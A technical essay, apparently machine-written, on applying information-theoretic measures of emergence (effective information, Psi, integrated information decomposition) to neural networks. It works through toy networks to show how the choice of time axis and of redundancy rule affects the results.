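# What counts as time when measures of emergence are applied to neural networks

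## What emergence measures assume about time

A system shows emergence when the whole has properties that none of its parts has alone, such as the turning of a flock of birds or the pressure of a gas. Philosophers have long argued about the idea, and in the past two decades researchers have also tried to measure it, mostly with information theory, the mathematics of how much we can learn about one quantity from another.

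The main measures compare a system's state at one moment with its state at a later one, and test whether the whole predicts the future in some way that the separate parts do not. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) explains why a single moment is not enough. At any instant, the parts together determine a collective property, such as the centre of a flock, so the property cannot contain anything that they lack. Any advantage it has over the individual parts lies in what it predicts.

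Flocks, gases and brains change in ordinary clock time, so the meaning of "later" is clear. It is less clear for artificial neural networks. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studied how the components of large language models combine information, and counted each generated word fragment as one time step. They say in their methods section that transformers, the networks behind these models, "permit multiple temporal interpretations", whereas the brain has a natural time.

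### Candidates for "later" in a neural network

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. The operations are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, computes a new list and passes it on. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs every token through the same stack of layers. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. To write text, a program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This loop is called autoregressive generation. The weights stay fixed during generation and change only in training, when an optimisation procedure adjusts them slightly after each batch of examples. Each adjustment is one training step.

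In a neural network, a "later" state can be the state at the next layer, the next token or the next training step. Recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in as input, also have time steps, as do agents that act in an environment. Any of these orderings can serve as a time axis. The lag is the number of steps along that axis between the two states being compared.

### Information across a lag

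The mutual information between two variables $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The unit is the bit when the logarithm is base 2 and the nat when it is natural. Independent variables share zero bits, while a fair coin toss and an exact record of it share one bit.

Let $X_t=(X_t^1,\dots,X_t^n)$ be the states of $n$ parts at time $t$, and $X_{t'}$ their states at a later time $t'=t+\ell$, where $\ell$ is the lag. The time-delayed mutual information (TDMI), $I(X_t;X_{t'})$, is the total information that the whole state at $t$ provides about the whole state at $t'$.

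A macro-variable $V_t$ is a summary computed from the states of all the parts, such as their average or their parity (whether the number of parts that are switched on is odd or even). Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, allow the summary to be noisy but require it to be supervenient, which means that $V_t$ adds nothing to the prediction of $X_{t'}$ once $X_t$ is fully known. When they looked for emergence in recordings from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain, they could not use the measured position of the animal's wrist as $V$, because the electrode readings do not determine it. They instead used the position that a decoder predicted from the readings.

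### Effective information

Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between a system's input state and its output state when the experimenter sets the input at random, with every state equally likely. Of all distributions over a given set of states, the uniform one has the maximum entropy, that is, the most uncertainty. Erik Hoel and colleagues, who built a theory of causal emergence on EI, chose it because it presupposes nothing about the input. For a system with $N$ states that moves from state $i$ to state $j$ with probability $T_{ij}$, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, give the formula

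$$EI=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\log_2\frac{N\,T_{ij}}{\sum_k T_{kj}}$$

No data enter it. EI belongs to the transition rule, whichever states the system happens to visit.

Hoel tests for emergence by grouping micro-states into fewer macro-states, working out the transition rule for the groups, and subtracting the micro EI from the macro EI. A positive difference counts as causal emergence. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a system of four states. If the system is in any of the first three, its next state is one of those three, each with probability 1/3, and if it is in the fourth, it stays there. The micro EI is 0.81 bits. Merging the first three states leaves two macro-states, and the system never leaves whichever one it is in. The macro EI is therefore 1 bit, which is 0.19 bits higher.

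The extra 0.19 bits come from resetting the input odds when the method changes scale. A uniform choice among the four micro-states lands in the merged group three times out of four. With those odds the macro description would carry 0.81 bits, exactly the micro value. It reaches 1 bit because the method resets the odds to half and half. Rosas and colleagues point out that, under any single distribution, a summary cannot carry more information about the future than the full state does, so the comparison needs a fresh maximum-entropy input at each scale. They object that such inputs may give weight to transitions the system never makes, and that the method requires exact knowledge of the micro-level rule. The second objection is weak for a neural network, since anyone who has the weights can compute the rule. The first is more serious, because activations drawn uniformly at random need not resemble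 any that real images or sentences produce.

### Ψ, Δ and Γ

The criteria of Rosas and colleagues work with whatever distribution the data have. On their definition a macro-variable is causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. Testing this directly is expensive in large systems, so they offer three shortcuts built from ordinary mutual information between pairs of variables:

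$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t'})-\sum_j I(X_t^j;V_{t'})$$

$$\Delta=\max_j\Big(I(V_t;X_{t'}^j)-\sum_i I(X_t^i;X_{t'}^j)\Big)$$

$$\Gamma=\max_j I(V_t;X_{t'}^j)$$

Ψ is the information the macro-variable $V$ gives about its own later value, minus the information the parts give about that value when taken one at a time. If Ψ is above zero, $V$ is causally emergent. Δ makes the corresponding comparison for the later values of individual parts, and a value above zero establishes downward causation, in which a collective property helps to predict the future of a particular part. Γ is the most information $V$ gives about the later value of any single part. When Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, $V$ predicts its own future but not that of any single part, which Rosas and colleagues call causal decoupling.

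Two of their toy systems show the difference. In both, the parts are initially random bits. Suppose first that each new state is a random string with the same parity as the old one. Parity then predicts its own future perfectly and no single bit predicts anything, so Ψ is 1 bit and Γ is 0. Now suppose that the old parity sets the first bit of the new state and coin flips set the rest. Δ is 1 bit, which is downward causation. But the new parity depends on the coin flips, so the old parity does not help predict it, and Ψ is 0.

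The second system therefore contains an emergent effect that Ψ misses. The criteria are sufficient but not necessary, so a zero or negative Ψ is inconclusive. Redundancy also lowers Ψ, because the sum over parts counts shared information once for every part that holds it. If ten parts are copies of one bit that never changes, and $V$ is that bit, Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. Rosas and colleagues found a milder case in a simulated flock. When the birds did not avoid one another, the flock's centre predicted its own path well, but the individual birds' contributions added up to more, so the criterion was not met.

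### Splitting information among the parts

To avoid counting the same information twice, one has to separate what the parts share from what each has alone. Partial information decomposition (PID) does this for several sources and one target. With two sources it splits the total into four terms:

$$I(X^1,X^2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}^1+\mathrm{Un}^2+\mathrm{Syn}$$

Redundancy (Red) is information about $Y$ that either source provides by itself. Unique information (Un) comes from only one source. Synergy (Syn) is available only from the two together. If the sources are two random bits and $Y$ records whether they differ, neither bit alone gives any information about $Y$, but the two together determine it, so there is one bit of synergy and no redundant or unique information. Rosas and colleagues proved that a system can have a causally emergent macro-variable if and only if its parts have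 synergy about the system's future.

PID treats the future as a single block, so it shows where information comes from but not where it goes. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which applies the four-way split at both moments. Pairing the four ways of holding information now with the four ways of holding it later gives 16 terms that add up to the TDMI. $\mathrm{Un}^1\to\mathrm{Un}^1$ is information that stays in part 1. $\mathrm{Un}^1\to\mathrm{Un}^2$ is information that moves from part 1 to part 2. $\mathrm{Syn}\to\mathrm{Un}^1$ is a form of downward causation. $\mathrm{Syn}\to\mathrm{Syn}$, or persistent synergy, is information that the two parts hold jointly both now and later, and it is the two-part version of causal decoupling.

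Mediano and colleagues compare three two-bit systems to show what the finer split adds. In the first, the second bit copies the first; in the second, the parity of the pair sets the first bit; in the third, only the parity carries over to the next step. An older measure of integration, the TDMI minus the information each part carries about its own future, gives 1 bit for all three systems, while ΦID assigns that bit to a different term in each.

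The decomposition does not determine its own numbers. Two-source PID has three equations for four unknowns, and ΦID has 15 for 16, so each needs an added rule. A common one is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets redundancy equal to the smallest amount that any single source reveals about the target:

$$\mathrm{Red}=\min\{I(X^1;Y),\,I(X^2;Y)\}$$

ΦID needs the rule on both sides, with the later parts also taking the role of sources about the earlier ones. For the one quantity that this leaves open, *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021), a preprint on the framework, takes the minimum over all pairs of an earlier and a later part:

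$$\mathrm{Red}\to\mathrm{Red}=\min_{i,j}I(X_t^i;X_{t'}^j)$$

*DIPHINE* (2026), a method that estimates the 16 terms with a neural network, adopts the same extension.

MMI is simple to compute, and Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call it canonical for Gaussian variables. They warn that in other settings it may be inappropriate and gives only an upper bound on redundancy. In two-source PID, synergy equals $I(X^1,X^2;Y)-I(X^1;Y)-I(X^2;Y)+\mathrm{Red}$, so overstating redundancy overstates synergy by the same amount.

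In ΦID, the MMI redundancy rule can assign persistent synergy to two units that never interact. Suppose each unit holds its own random bit and keeps it. The TDMI is 2 bits, and the natural description is that each unit stores one. Persistent synergy equals the pair's synergy about the joint future, minus its synergy about each later part, plus its synergy about what the later parts share. Under MMI the first term is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, because each unit alone gives one bit about the joint future and the rule counts that bit as redundant, although the two bits have nothing in common. The synergy about each later part is 0. The last term is 1 bit, because the pair gives one bit about each later part while neither unit gives any information about the other's future. Persistent synergy is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 bits, and negative values in other terms of the decomposition bring the total back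 to 2.

Mediano and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with a second redundancy rule. When they compared two rules across 1,053 datasets, the results for an aggregate of the synergy and transfer terms were closely correlated (0.95). This agreement is reassuring about the aggregate, but it is little evidence about persistent synergy alone, because the aggregate is zero for the two idle units. Anyone who reads persistent synergy as a sign of integration first has to check how much each part keeps its own value from one step to the next.

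### What the definitions ask of a time axis

EI requires only a map from input states to output states and a chosen distribution over the inputs. The inputs and outputs can have different numbers of variables. For example, a layer that turns 100 activations into 10 has an EI once someone fixes the range of the inputs. The range has to be fixed because no uniform distribution covers the whole number line. Comparing scales also requires a sensible grouping of states for both the inputs and the outputs.

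Ψ requires a macro-variable that means the same thing at both moments, though the algebra does not enforce this. If $V_t$ were the average activation of one layer and $V_{t'}$ the parity of another, a positive Ψ would still prove synergy between the earlier parts, but it would not show, as people take it to, that a collective property predicts its own future.

Interpreting ΦID also requires the same parts at both moments, although the mathematics does not. *The Fast Möbius Transform* (2024) points out that ΦID can decompose the mutual information between any two sets of variables, but the names of its terms assume that each part persists over time. If we swap the labels of the two later parts, all storage ($\mathrm{Un}^1\to\mathrm{Un}^1$) becomes transfer ($\mathrm{Un}^1\to\mathrm{Un}^2$), even though the system hasn't changed. In a neural network, unit 7 of one layer may have nothing in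 common with unit 7 of the next except its number. Transformers partly avoid this problem because their layers all read from and add to one vector, the residual stream, whose coordinates are the same throughout the stack.

Even with fixed labels, the results depend on what counts as a part. Mediano and colleagues give an example in their 2021 review. If $Y$ is the parity of two random bits, the bits have one bit of synergy about $Y$. If we instead describe the same pair by its parity and its first bit, that synergy becomes unique information. They argue that a theory of parts and wholes should depend on how the parts are chosen. This is easy to accept for brain regions or birds, but in a neural network it is much less obvious whether the parts should be single neurons, attention heads (the units that move information between token positions) or other directions in activation space.

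Mediano and colleagues define ΦID for Markovian systems, whose next state depends only on the present one. Rosas and colleagues list the assumptions of full observation and Markovian dynamics as limits of their own framework. If earlier states also matter, comparing two moments misses part of what passes from past to future. Whether a network is Markovian depends on what the analyst treats as its state. In a plain stack of layers, the complete activations of one layer determine those of the next, but a state made up of one summary number per component generally does not determine the next state.

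### What estimation adds

All these measures need a joint distribution over the earlier and later states, so the states must vary. A trained network with fixed weights and one fixed input computes the same activations every time, and mutual information is then zero by definition. The variation can come from different inputs, injected noise, random choice among likely tokens, or repeated training runs from different starting weights. Mediano and colleagues (2025) accept any input distribution consistent with the system's dynamics and use the stationary one, which the dynamics leave unchanged. The result can support causal claims if the data come from deliberate interventions and some further conditions hold, while data from passive observation support claims about prediction.

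With many independent runs, one can estimate the distribution for a single pair of moments, so nothing has to stay constant along the axis treated as time. Rosas and colleagues did this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. They set two moving patterns on a collision course, varied the patterns and their positions from trial to trial, and compared the first state of each trial with the state 1,000 updates later. These two states look quite different, but that does not invalidate the estimate. Ψ was 0.58 for a macro-variable that recorded which kinds of pattern were present.

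With a single long series, the analyst has to pool pairs of states from different moments and treat them as draws from one distribution. This is legitimate only if the series is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time. Suppose a unit is always off in the first half of every run and always on in the second. Its state at any given moment is certain, so knowing its present state adds no information about its future state. Yet pairs pooled over the run show nearly one bit of mutual information, all of it produced by the change in the unit's statistics. This estimation method therefore requires stationarity, but the definitions of EI, Ψ and ΦID do not include it, and *Reconciling emergences* assumes it in only one side result.

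Time-homogeneity, a separate assumption, means that a system follows the same update rule at every step. A language model comes close across tokens because it applies the same weights at each one, but not across layers, which each have their own weights. A measure taken between two particular moments does not require time-homogeneity, but pooling data across steps does, as does any claim that one number describes the system's dynamics as a whole. Pooling steps that follow different rules can hide information, just as drift can create it. For example, if a unit copies a random bit at odd steps and flips it at even steps, every step transmits a full bit, but the pooled pairs show no information.

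No definition fixes the lag. In the macaque recordings, Ψ was 1.275 at a lag of 8 milliseconds and met the criterion at lags up to about 0.2 seconds. At longer lags, the decoded movement was hardly a better predictor than single electrodes. A study that reports only one lag therefore doesn't show how its result varies with lag.

### Choices that the theory leaves open

Riedl and Rosas write that the theory does not specify which parts, target, timescale or redundancy measure to use. This admission carries some weight because Rosas helped create both the Ψ criteria and ΦID. They note that a part of a language model could be a neuron, an attention head, an expert (one of several interchangeable sub-networks) or a layer. They ask researchers to justify such choices theoretically and to test whether their results hold under other choices.

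Their "timescale" is the lag $\ell$, which they write explicitly into the formula for Ψ. The lag is measured in steps, and in a neural network someone first has to decide what a step is. The robustness checks they cite as examples vary the kind of part, the target and the redundancy rule, but not the time axis.

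## One small network measured along three axes

The network here is an invented example, small enough that the measures can be calculated by hand from their definitions. The first layer holds two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are independent fair coin tosses. The second layer copies them. The macro-variable $V$ is the parity of a layer, $x_1\oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match.

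### From one layer to the next

The second layer copies the first exactly, so the TDMI is 2 bits. The parity of the first layer determines the parity of the second, so the two parities share 1 bit of information. Neither bit of the first layer alone gives any information about the second layer's parity, so Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. Γ is 0 because the first layer's parity gives no information about either individual bit of the second. By the criteria of Rosas and colleagues, parity is therefore causally emergent and causally decoupled in this network, even though the network computes nothing.

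Their own example of decoupling, in which each new state is a random string with the old parity, has the same Ψ and Γ as the copying network. No single bit predicts anything in that example, whereas each bit in the copying network perfectly predicts its own copy, and the two copies together determine the parity. Ψ is the same for both systems because it subtracts only the information each bit gives on its own about the later parity, not the information the two bits give together. This result is correct by the definition, which requires only that some property predict what no single part predicts. The definition leaves open whether this should be called "emergence" when the parts simply persist.

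Hoel's comparison gives the opposite result. The four possible states of the first layer lead to four different states of the second, so the micro EI is 2 bits. Parity has two states, so its EI is 1 bit, which is 1 bit lower. No grouping could have a higher EI than the micro description, because a network that maps its $N$ states one-to-one already has the highest possible EI, $\log_2 N$, and any grouping leaves fewer than $N$ states.

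A layer that computes $(x_1\oplus x_2,\;x_2)$ instead of copying its input also loses no information, so the TDMI and the micro EI are still 2 bits. The parity of the new layer, however, is $x_1\oplus x_2\oplus x_2=x_1$. The old parity gives no information about $x_1$, while the old first unit determines it, so Ψ is 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 bit. Δ is 1 bit, because the old parity determines the new first unit and neither old bit predicts it alone. By these criteria, the network now shows downward causation instead of decoupling.

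The XOR layer moves the old parity from the pair of units into the first unit, so computing $V$ with the same formula now measures something else. If we use the new first unit as the later macro-variable, Ψ is 1 bit again. With the original formula, Ψ is −1 bit across one layer but +1 bit across two, because a second XOR layer turns $(x_1\oplus x_2,\;x_2)$ back into $(x_1,x_2)$.

### From one token to the next

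Suppose the copying network reads a sequence of tokens, and each token supplies a pair of input bits. Each bit flips with probability 0.1 from one token to the next. The analyst now compares the second layer at one token with the same layer at the next.

For a fair bit that flips with probability $p$, the mutual information between the old value and the new one is

$$1-H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

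With $p=0.1$, each unit carries 0.531 bits about its own next state, and the TDMI is 1.06 bits. Parity changes when exactly one of the two bits flips, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so parity carries 1 − H(0.18) = 0.32 bits about its own next value. A single unit still gives no information about the later parity, so Ψ is 0.32 bits, and Γ is again 0. If we compare tokens five steps apart, Ψ drops below 0.01 bits.

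If the input bits are instead redrawn at random for every token, the TDMI and Ψ along the token axis are both 0. The weights are the same in both cases, and from layer to layer the network still has a TDMI of 2 bits and a Ψ of 1 bit at every token. The measures along the token axis reflect how slowly the input changes.

EI shows this more directly, because calculating it requires choosing what to set at random. If an experimenter sets the units at one token, the next pair of input bits overwrites them, and the EI is 0. If the experimenter instead sets the bits in the source of the text, the EI is 1.06 bits, but that is a property of the source. A model that reads its own output is different, because a change at one token can reach the next through the text.

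In the XOR network, Ψ is +0.53 bits across tokens but −1 bit across the layer. The parity of the network's second layer is $x_1$, a single input bit. The parity at one token gives 0.531 bits of information about the parity at the next, which neither unit of the layer predicts alone. The positive value reflects a slowly changing input bit that the network happens to store jointly in two units.

### From one training step to the next

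For the training axis, give the copying layer one adjustable weight per unit. Training has brought both weights close to their best values, and they now fluctuate. Each step pulls each weight a tenth of the way back to its best value and adds independent Gaussian noise. Neither weight affects the other. Successive values of a weight then have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, and for Gaussian variables

$$I(w_t;w_{t+1})=-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)=-\tfrac12\ln 0.19=0.83\ \text{nats}$$

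The TDMI of the pair is twice that of a single weight, or 1.66 nats. Parity makes no sense for continuous weights, so $V$ is their average instead. The average also has a lag-1 correlation of 0.9 and carries 0.83 nats about its own next value. Each weight alone carries 0.26 nats about the next average. Subtracting both contributions leaves a Ψ of 0.31 nats, which is positive, so the two weights meet the criterion for emergence even though they are unconnected.

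Adding more independent weights makes the result look stronger. As their number grows, Ψ for their average approaches 0.43 nats and Γ approaches 0, which is the criterion for causal decoupling. In *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025) found this behaviour in a chain of random walkers. These are particles that take random steps while a force pulls each one back toward its home position and springs link it to its neighbours. Without the springs, and with a pull of one tenth per step, the walkers are mathematically the same as our weights. The centre of mass of many unlinked walkers met the criterion for decoupling, and Ψ fell when the springs were switched on. Liardi, Sas and colleagues suggest calling such a variable "statistically autonomous", meaning that it follows a simple law of its own, which doesn't require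 its parts to interact. They also warn against reading the size of Ψ as an amount of emergence.

A recent correction to Ψ makes this problem worse. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) addresses Ψ's repeated subtraction of shared information, which hides emergence in large systems. The correction adds back the excess, which the paper's case studies compute with the MMI rule. For our two weights, that rule treats 0.26 nats as shared although the weights have nothing in common, so the corrected Ψ rises from 0.31 to 0.57 nats. The correction suits flocks, where the birds do duplicate one another's information, but one should check that parts share information before applying it to any that may be independent.

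### Why self-prediction counts as persistent synergy

The MMI rule causes a larger problem in ΦID. As we saw when the rule was introduced, it assigns 2 bits of persistent synergy to two random bits that keep their values. The same thing happens on every axis, and the general case can be shown in a few lines.

Let two independent units each carry $a$ bits (or nats) about their own future. ΦID under MMI needs nine mutual informations, one for each choice of "unit 1, unit 2 or both" now and later:

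- Each unit gives $a$ about its own future and 0 about the other's.
- Each unit gives $a$ about the joint future, and the pair gives $a$ about each unit's future.
- The pair gives $2a$ about the joint future.

The 16 terms form a lattice, an ordering in which each position has a running total that includes everything below it. Under MMI, the total at a position is the smallest mutual information among the sources and targets listed there. For example, the total for information that is redundant now and held by the pair later is the smaller of what unit 1 and unit 2 each give about the joint future, which is $a$. To get a term, we take its total and subtract all the terms below it. The results are:

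| Now ↓ / Later → | Redundant | Unique to 1 | Unique to 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | $a$ |
| Unique to 1 | 0 | $a$ | 0 | $-a$ |
| Unique to 2 | 0 | 0 | $a$ | $-a$ |
| Synergistic | $a$ | $-a$ | $-a$ | $2a$ |

The table adds up to $2a$, as it must, and persistent synergy alone equals $2a$. The negative entries are permissible, and *DIPHINE* notes that extending MMI to ΦID can produce them. A study that reports only the bottom right corner omits them.

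In the top right and bottom left corners of the table, MMI again wrongly counts equal amounts of information as shared information, once about the joint future and once about the joint past. Each error adds $a$ to persistent synergy. If we set the redundancy between independent units to zero in both directions, the table reduces to two entries of $a$, one for each unit storing its own information.

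With unequal units, persistent synergy is twice the smaller of the two self-predictions. In our example it is 2 bits across the copying layer, 1.06 bits across tokens when the input bits flip one time in ten, and 1.66 nats across training steps. It is zero only where the bits are drawn independently at each token. Halving the learning rate, so that each step pulls a weight back by a twentieth instead of a tenth, raises the correlation to 0.95 and persistent synergy to 2.33 nats, although the weights are only moving more slowly and are no more integrated than before.

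Systems that change their input score lower than the layer that only copies it. The XOR layer and the system that preserves only parity each have 1 bit of persistent synergy, half the copying layer's value.

This matters for language models because researchers use persistent synergy to rank a model's components. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) record the size of each attention head's output at every generated token. For each pair of heads, they use persistent synergy as a "composition" score and information that stays redundant as a "preservation" score. Under MMI, two unrelated heads whose outputs change slowly would get $2a$ for composition and 0 for preservation, the reverse of what the names suggest. The paper puts every series on a common scale, but this does not remove the effect, because rescaling a variable leaves its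 mutual information unchanged. How much of a real head's score comes from this effect depends on how strongly its activity persists from token to token.

### Published discussion of the effect

Varley (2024), in *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information*, made the main criticism of minimum mutual information (MMI) synergy using two systems of two bits each. In the first, the bits are unconnected and each alternates between 0 and 1. In the second, only the parity of the two bits is preserved from step to step. Whole-minus-sum integrated information is the system's time-delayed mutual information (TDMI) minus the information each part carries about its own future. It was 0 bits for the unconnected system and 1 bit for the parity system, as one would hope. MMI synergy was 1 bit for both, so it could not tell them apart.

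For the unconnected pair, Varley's synergy is half the TDMI, while the persistent synergy in the table above is all of it. Both values are correct because they measure different quantities. Varley computes the synergy of the two earlier units about their joint future, which is the sum of the bottom row, $a-a-a+2a=a$. Persistent synergy is one entry in that row, and it is larger than the sum because two of the other entries are negative. Liardi and colleagues likewise found an even split between synergy and redundancy for two unlinked walkers. Studies that report persistent synergy are therefore subject to twice the effect Varley described.

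He also showed that synergy can increase when two units are disconnected, as long as each keeps its own persistence. If a rigid rod joins two walkers, observing either one is enough to know about both, so all the information is redundant and synergy is 0. Without the rod, each walker carries information that the other lacks, and half the total counts as synergy. Liardi and colleagues concluded that MMI synergy is closer to a measure of complementarity (how much the parts add to one another's information) than of interaction.

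Sas and colleagues defend MMI by citing work in which it behaves much like other redundancy rules in Gaussian systems. That agreement concerns the information that several sources give about one target. But our two weights are also Gaussian, and their persistent synergy is still spurious.

### Other measures

The obvious fix is a rule that gives independent units no redundancy about their joint future. Common change in surprisal (CCS), which compares how two sources change the probability of each outcome, does this in the copying network. Knowing either bit reduces surprisal about the next state by 1 bit, and knowing both reduces it by 2, so redundancy and synergy about the joint future are both 0.

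This repair conflicts with Ψ. Parity in the copying network has a Ψ of 1 bit, which makes it causally emergent, and under Rosas and colleagues' theorems, emergence requires synergy. Any decomposition that satisfies the conditions of those theorems must therefore give the copying network some synergy, but CCS gives it none. Anyone who thinks idle units have no synergy must also give up the standard reading of Ψ.

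Rosas and colleagues also offer a measure that avoids negative terms. They consider every variable that can be computed from the whole state, possibly with added noise, but is independent of each individual part. Synergy is the most information any such variable provides about the future. In the copying network, parity provides the most, so synergy is 1 bit, all of it persistent. From token to token, synergy is 0.32 bits. These values equal Ψ and are well below the 2 bits and 1.06 bits under MMI, but idle units still get a nonzero value. Existing algorithms for this measure can handle only fairly small systems.

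Whole-minus-sum integrated information gives zero for idle units on all three axes. Redundancy can push it below zero because it is subtracted twice, so a revised version adds the doubly subtracted redundancy back. For two walkers first observed at step 2, Liardi and colleagues found that both versions increased with spring strength as long as the second observation came no later than about step 7, a lag of about five steps. Over longer lags, stronger springs gave lower values. The same reversal occurred when they replaced one of the walkers with the centre of mass, so both measures depend on the lag and on keeping parts and wholes separate.

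Liardi and colleagues also tried an intervention in which they started the two walkers from a maximum-entropy state, removing the correlations that the springs had built up over time. At short lags, the synergistic share of information then rose with spring strength, instead of falling as it had before. The intervention corrects this trend, but MMI still assigns synergy to unlinked walkers because they are independent with or without it.

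### Null models

Another approach is to keep the MMI rule and estimate what value to expect by default. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, NuMIT, in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*. It generates many random systems with the same total mutual information as the real one, decomposes each, and reports where the real system's synergy ranks among theirs.

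They were addressing a different distortion, in which the share of synergy changes with the total amount of information even when the relation between sources and target stays the same. In one of their Gaussian examples, adding noise turned a system dominated by synergy into one dominated by redundancy, and dividing by the total did not correct this. Among random Gaussian systems with a total of 1 nat, most of the information was unique to one source, while at 3 nats synergy dominated.

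In brain recordings, raw synergy and total information were both lower under LSD, ketamine and psilocybin than under placebo, but synergy was higher under all three drugs when NuMIT ranked it against the null systems. The choice of redundancy rule also mattered less with NuMIT. The correlation between the drug effects on synergy under MMI and under CCS ranged from −0.44 to 0.22 across the drugs when each term was divided by the total, and from 0.69 to 0.79 with NuMIT.

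NuMIT does not remove the effect of self-prediction. Its random systems match the real one in total information but not in how much each unit predicts itself, and their units generally influence one another. Two idle units are therefore ranked against coupled systems and are not guaranteed to rank low. The published method covers only the decomposition with a single target. Liardi and colleagues list ΦID as a possible extension and stress that a null model must suit the hypothesis being tested.

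To test whether two units interact, a suitable null model would preserve each unit's persistence and break the link between them. An analyst could pair unit 1 from one run with unit 2 from another, using different inputs for the layer axis, different texts for the token axis, or different training runs for the training axis. The two units are then independent, and their persistent synergy under MMI is twice the smaller self-prediction. Subtracting this from the measured value leaves 0 bits for the copying layer. The XOR layer keeps 1 bit because its first unit does not predict itself, which makes the null value 0. The parity-preserving system also keeps its 1 bit.

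The corrected value can still mislead. Suppose the two weights remain uncoupled but the noise that moves them has a correlation of 0.5, as it might if both respond to the same training examples. Persistent synergy falls from 1.66 to 1.55 nats, so the corrected value is −0.11 nats. The negative sign reflects shared information and does not rule out interaction in other cases. On the token axis, no shuffling of this kind can distinguish interaction in the network from interaction in the text. If the text preserves parity while its individual bits vary at random, the copying network inherits that pattern, and the corrected persistent synergy of 1 bit comes from a real interaction in the text.

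## Layer depth as time in small classifiers

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, introduced a way to measure EI between neighbouring layers of a network. They wanted to know why trained networks generalise, meaning they perform well on data outside their training set. They argued that generalisation must depend on how a network's connections handle any input, so they looked for a measure that does not depend on a particular dataset.

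The procedure replaces one layer's activations with random values, drawn independently and uniformly across each unit's range, and computes the next layer from them. It divides each unit's range into equal bins and, for each of many random draws, records which bin every unit in the two layers falls into. EI is the mutual information between the joint states of the two layers, so the step from one layer to the next takes the place of a time step. The order of the random draws makes no difference to the result, although the paper's preprint also calls them a "time-series".

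The EI of a single connection depends on its weight. EI is low when the weight is near zero, because almost nothing is transmitted, and when the weight is very large, because almost any input drives the receiving unit to its limit. For ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, EI peaks at a weight of 1. It peaks at $e\approx2.72$ for sigmoid units, which squeeze any input into the range from 0 to 1, and at about 1.31 for tanh units, whose range is −1 to 1. The largest weights in a network therefore do not necessarily carry the most information.

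### Results on two small tasks

Marrow and colleagues trained sigmoid networks on two standard tasks. The Iris network sorts flowers into three species from four measurements and has layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. The MNIST network recognises handwritten digits and has layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units. To reduce the computation needed for EI, they shrank the images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and left out the digits 5 to 9. They trained each network three times from different starting weights and tracked the EI of every layer during training, calculating each value from 10 million random samples.

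EI changed most while the loss, the error that training reduces, was falling fastest. It was mostly flat during overfitting, when performance on the training data diverged from performance on new data. Versions of the MNIST network with tanh and ReLU units behaved similarly. Training steps only order these measurements. Each value of EI compares two layers of a network whose weights are fixed at that moment, so the time axis is still depth.

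The match with the loss is weaker evidence than it may seem. EI depends only on the weights, and the loss tends to fall fastest when the weights are changing fastest, so many other functions of the weights would show the same pattern. Comparing EI with a simpler measure, such as the size of the weight changes, would show whether EI adds anything. The flat stretch also gives some reason to doubt that EI will explain generalisation, because the gap between performance on old and new data was opening while EI stayed the same.

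### Sensitivity, degeneracy and joint effects

Marrow and colleagues split EI into two parts. Sensitivity is the sum, over all connections, of the information each connection carries when only its own input unit varies. Degeneracy is sensitivity minus EI, which they interpret as information lost because connections overlap.

They also propose a feedforward version of integrated information, $\phi_{\text{feedforward}}=EI-EI_{\text{parts}}$. The whole earlier layer varies at random, and $EI_{\text{parts}}$ is the sum of the mutual information between each earlier unit and each later unit. The usual theory of integrated information gives zero for any feedforward network because nothing feeds back. This version measures only whether the units of a layer have joint effects on the next layer.

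The copying and XOR layers from the previous section show how these quantities behave. The table adds a layer that sends one bit to two units (all values in bits):

| Layer | EI | Sensitivity | Degeneracy | $EI_{\text{parts}}$ | $\phi_{\text{feedforward}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying: $(x_1,x_2)$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| XOR: $(x_1\oplus x_2,\,x_2)$ | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubling: $(x,x)$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

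The copying layer gets a $\phi_{\text{feedforward}}$ of 0, which is more sensible than its positive Ψ and persistent synergy. The value would still be 0 if the layer swapped its two bits, because $EI_{\text{parts}}$ includes every pair of units and so can be computed without matching each later unit to an earlier one. This is an advantage when units do not persist from layer to layer.

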